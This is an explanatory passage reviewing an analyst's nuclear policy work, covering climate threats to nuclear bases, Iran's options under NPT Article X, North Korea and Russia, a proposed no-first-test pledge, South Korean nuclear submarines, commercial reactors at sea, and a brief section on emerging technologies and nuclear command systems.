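The paper's five formal recommendations apply to the whole nuclear force. Kwong wants the Defense and Energy departments to assess every nuclear site and publish as much of the results as secrecy allows. She acknowledges that publishing weaknesses might make the deterrent look less credible, but argues that openness would help outside experts contribute and make it harder for officials to neglect repairs. She also recommends regularly updated climate modelling, and exercises in which officials work through a climate disaster at a nuclear base, including a disaster that an adversary tries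 to exploit.

Another recommendation is to center planning on the nuclear mission. The Pentagon's climate tool ranks bases by their exposure to hazards but does not account for how much the mission depends on each base. Kings Bay might therefore rank below a more exposed base that would be much easier to replace.

Finally, Kwong proposes "Impact of Environment Statements", which would examine how the environment could affect a major project. American law already requires agencies to study a project's effects on the environment, but only nine of the nearly 1,000 pages in the Sentinel missile's study explicitly discuss climate change. She urged Congress to use the defence bill for fiscal year 2024 to require the first Impact of Environment Statement, for the B-21 bomber. The expense of delays and repairs would be a reason for these studies even without evidence that deterrence would fail.

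The Pentagon responded in general terms and named none of the three bases. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, it said that it was preparing for climate change while protecting key systems, and that failing to adapt would reduce its military capability. Other arms control specialists have been sympathetic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes much the same case about Kings Bay and the B-2, but mostly repeats the argument rather than testing it.

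Federal support for this work has become less certain since then. Maloney warned in April 2025 that the Trump administration might halt climate measures at naval bases. In June 2026, Democratic members of Congress from Virginia asked the Pentagon to restore a resilience post at the Norfolk naval base, which is not one of Kwong's sites. They said the pilot programme behind the post had gone dark under the administration (Hafner 2026, *Virginia congressional Democrats push DOD to reinstate resilience position*). At Kings Bay, the Pentagon's conservation programme appears to have continued under a different description. A recent REPI fact sheet, which uses the new name Department of War, presents its investments there as a way to strengthen "mission readiness".

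## Policy analysis of treaties, testing, naval reactors and AI

The arguments in Kwong's policy articles are based on treaty texts, government conduct and scenarios. Three of the articles, published between November 2024 and July 2025, are about whether Iran will leave the NPT. The others deal mainly with North Korea, nuclear testing and reactors at sea.

### How a state can leave the NPT

Article X of the NPT gives every member the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state what the events are. No court or vote has to confirm its judgment that the events are serious enough.

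North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that it had only one more day to wait. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Treaty members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

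Withdrawing from the NPT would end Iran's promise not to build a bomb. It would also end the main legal basis for inspections, because Iran's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, lasts only as long as Iran belongs to the treaty.

### The threat as a bargaining tool

In *Will Iran Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, published by the defence website War on the Rocks on 1 November 2024, Kwong argued that the United States and a broader coalition of concerned states should anticipate a withdrawal and do their best to prevent it. Israel had bombed military sites in Iran six days before the article appeared, and calls within the country to leave the treaty were growing.

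*Bargaining Short of the Bomb*, from April 2025, treats the threat of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible bargaining tool. This could work partly because Article X lets a member lawfully give notice, though it may not build a bomb while it belongs to the treaty. The three-month notice period gives other governments time to make an offer, and a state can suspend its notice at the last moment, as North Korea did in 1993. Iran could also threaten to give notice without doing so, which would carry even less risk.

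The threat matters because other governments want inspectors in Iran. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That is enough for around ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Leaving the treaty, however, would strengthen the case for attacking Iran's nuclear sites and embarrass Russia and China, whose special status as nuclear powers depends on the treaty. Iran would also lose the threat of withdrawal as leverage. A government that mainly wants concessions therefore has good reason to keep talking about withdrawal while staying in.

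Kwong's emphasis on prevention makes sense because other governments would have few good options after a withdrawal. In 2009, the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment. That right would be of limited use against Iran, which enriches its own uranium. Russia or China could veto any new UN sanctions.

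Rewarding Iran for staying in the treaty has a drawback too, because other members could learn that threatening to leave brings rewards. A coalition could reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties in advance and combining them with an offer. But governments that already disagree about Iran would have to agree on those penalties before they knew what the crisis looked like.

### Iran since the 2025 attacks

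Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which took effect on 2 July, but did not give notice of withdrawal. Kwong returned to the question in July in a commentary for *Emissary*, Carnegie's blog.

In August, Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iranian officials had threatened that Iran would leave the NPT if this happened, but it stayed in.

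Inspectors later returned to some Iranian sites, but by the end of 2025 they had not regained access to the bombed enrichment plants. Iran had therefore gained much of the secrecy that leaving the NPT would offer, and could still threaten to leave. Suspending inspections was less lawful than withdrawing, since the NPT lets members leave with notice but Iran's inspection agreement does not let it suspend inspections by passing a law.

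Negotiations continued in 2026 under a fragile ceasefire. In May President Trump called Iran's response to a peace plan "totally unacceptable", according to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 5/12/26* (2026). American and Iranian representatives met near Lake Lucerne in June. That month Defense One asked whether the United States could make new inspections work if Iran accepted them. The two countries also announced a memorandum of understanding. Britain, France, Germany and Italy responded that they were ready to lift nuclear sanctions, according to Carnegie Europe. James Acton, a Carnegie colleague of Kwong's, criticised the latest deal for using imprecise language to hide disagreements.

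Iran was probably still a member of the NPT in August 2026. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the year's nuclear risks in a paper written that month or later. It did not mention an Iranian withdrawal from the treaty, which would have been hard to leave out. It reported that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not succeeded so far.

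These events fit the view that Iran used the threat of withdrawal as a bargaining tool better than they fit a forecast that it would leave. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Iran's leaders expected withdrawal to bring more attacks. Iran has now been bombed and sanctioned without carrying out its threat, so other governments may take the next one less seriously.

The broad coalition that Kwong called for looks harder to build than it did in 2024. NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, which makes common rules on withdrawal unlikely in the near future. Four months later, Russia and China ended the mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026) noted.

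### Russia and North Korea

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Kwong had written about the two countries' growing ties in *What Russia's Embrace of North Korea Means for America*, published by *Foreign Affairs* on 15 November 2023. According to Carnegie's summary, she argued that North Korea was exploiting the rift between Russia and the West while seeking more advanced nuclear capabilities. She wanted Washington to substantially re-evaluate both its approach to the Korean Peninsula and the problems posed by the North Korean arsenal.

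Later events strengthened the first part of this argument. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops joined Russia's war against Ukraine that autumn. With Russian trade and diplomatic protection, North Korea needs the sanctions relief the United States could offer less. This is a good reason to reconsider American policy, but it does not settle whether Washington should aim for disarmament, limits on the North's arsenal or stronger deterrence.

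The article also reflects Kwong's wider interest in how nuclear rivalries affect one another. That June, *Response to “Multipolar Deterrence in the Emerging Nuclear Era”* (Kwong, 2023) had addressed the links between great-power and regional competition. More recently, she edited *A New Age of Nuclear Policy: Perspectives from Gen Z*, a collection on what Europeans and others can do to strengthen deterrence and reduce risks. Carnegie lists the collection ahead of her August 2026 commentary, so it is probably newer.

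### A no-first-test agreement

In February 2024 Kwong proposed a "no-first-test" agreement, in which each country would promise not to test a nuclear weapon unless another did first. Her commentary, *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998. That Norm Is Now Under Threat*, drew on a visit to Nevada, where the United States carried out more than 900 nuclear tests. Kwong wrote that seeing the scars there reinforced her belief that Washington must lead the way. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the year in the title. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had all stopped by 1996, and only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

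A treaty banning all nuclear explosions has existed since 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, three months before Kwong's commentary. A political pledge would be quicker, because an American president could make one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

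A no-first-test agreement would also be easier to abandon. Countries would have to agree on what counts as a test and be able to tell who had broken the promise, but very small underground explosions are hard to detect. The United States has already accused Russia of experiments that produced a small nuclear yield. Under the agreement, such an accusation could give a government an excuse to resume testing.

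The norm came under more pressure on 30 October 2025, when Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Even so, the announcement seemed to support Kwong's warning and made the United States look less likely to lead on a new agreement.

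### Nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea

That week, Trump also announced that South Korea could build a nuclear-powered submarine. Kwong wrote about the plan in *Foreign Policy* in November 2025, bringing together her early work on Korea and Carnegie's project on naval nuclear propulsion.

The main proliferation concern, as with AUKUS, is that submarine fuel falls outside normal inspection. Standard IAEA agreements allow this for non-explosive military uses if the state first makes an arrangement with the agency.

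South Korea could set a more difficult precedent than Australia under AUKUS. Australia is to receive sealed reactors that need no refuelling, and has promised not to enrich uranium for them. South Korea wants to build its own submarines, and the source of their fuel had not been decided when Trump made the announcement. Polls also regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, so other governments may be quicker to suspect its motives.

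Japan is considering similar vessels. Shizuka Kuramitsu, writing for Carnegie, argues that Japan should assess their costs and proliferation consequences much more carefully before investing.

### Commercial reactors at sea

Civilian reactors at sea raise a different problem because they fall between two regulatory systems. The IAEA treats them as nuclear projects, while the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, treats them as vessels. Kwong and Dalton examined this division in August 2026, in the week the IAEA launched ATLAS, an initiative to plan for floating nuclear power plants and nuclear-powered merchant ships. They warn that ATLAS could widen the division if it fails to bring the two systems together.

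They suggest that each side identify what it cannot do without. The nuclear community might insist on robust safeguards, which check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and the shipping community on efficient licensing. If the two cannot agree on a common vision, they could at least agree on which outcomes to avoid.

Responsibility is also hard to assign because a single ship could involve several government agencies, regulators, a shipbuilder, an operator, port authorities, insurers and lenders. Kwong and Dalton fear that important tasks could be missed by all of them. They propose deciding who is responsible for what at each stage, and giving some organisations overlapping duties so that one can catch what another misses.

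Kwong and Dalton see cost as another obstacle, and the overlap would probably add to it. Nuclear ships are expensive to build, so to repay the investment they would have to carry more cargo faster and farther and save on fuel over their lifetime. A rule requiring several licensed nuclear operators on every ship, for example, could make the ships unattractive to shipping companies. Kwong and Dalton expect wide adoption only once manufacturers can produce a proven design quickly and regulators can approve it easily.

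The record of the American cargo ship *Savannah* supports Kwong and Dalton's caution. The ship, which entered service in the 1960s, showed that a nuclear merchant ship could work but was too expensive to compete. Russia has operated a floating nuclear power plant since 2019, so Kwong and Dalton acknowledge that the next such plant would not be the first.

Their account of the regulatory problem is convincing, but they give no cost estimates and do not say who should decide when the two UN bodies disagree. The proposed exchange may also be harder than it sounds, since strong safeguards could slow licensing. Carnegie plans another publication on commercial reactors at sea. Its wider project also covers how naval propulsion affects nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose governments have banned nuclear weapons by treaty.

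### Emerging technologies and AI

Much of the concern in nuclear policy about emerging technologies focuses on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that detect attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces.

Kwong's closest documented link to the subject is *Remaining relevant* (2020), a King's College London report by Heather Williams, for whom she worked as a research assistant. Williams thanks Kwong and four others for "valuable inputs" without saying what they contributed. Williams is the sole author, so the report is not evidence of Kwong's own views.

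Williams argues that the NPT will become irrelevant if its members ignore emerging technologies. One of her examples is a cyberattack on a satellite that carries both conventional and nuclear communications. The attacker might want only to disrupt conventional forces, but the other side could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. But AI could help intelligence agencies find patterns in large amounts of data, giving leaders a better understanding of an adversary during a crisis.

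The report recommends adding emerging technologies to the P5 Process and creating a Track 1.5 commission on them, led by states without nuclear weapons. NPT members were slow to take up the subject. Their 2022 review conference's draft final document, which Russia blocked, used the word "technology" 27 times, but only once about how new technologies affect nuclear risks or disarmament (Williams 2024, *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*).

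Kwong also assisted Williams on a project about social media and conflict escalation, according to the European Leadership Network. A leader's post or a false report could spread during a crisis and cause another government to misread events. The topic is related to Kwong's interest in elite messaging, but it is not in itself AI research. Kwong is not known to have set out a view on AI in any article, talk or interview.
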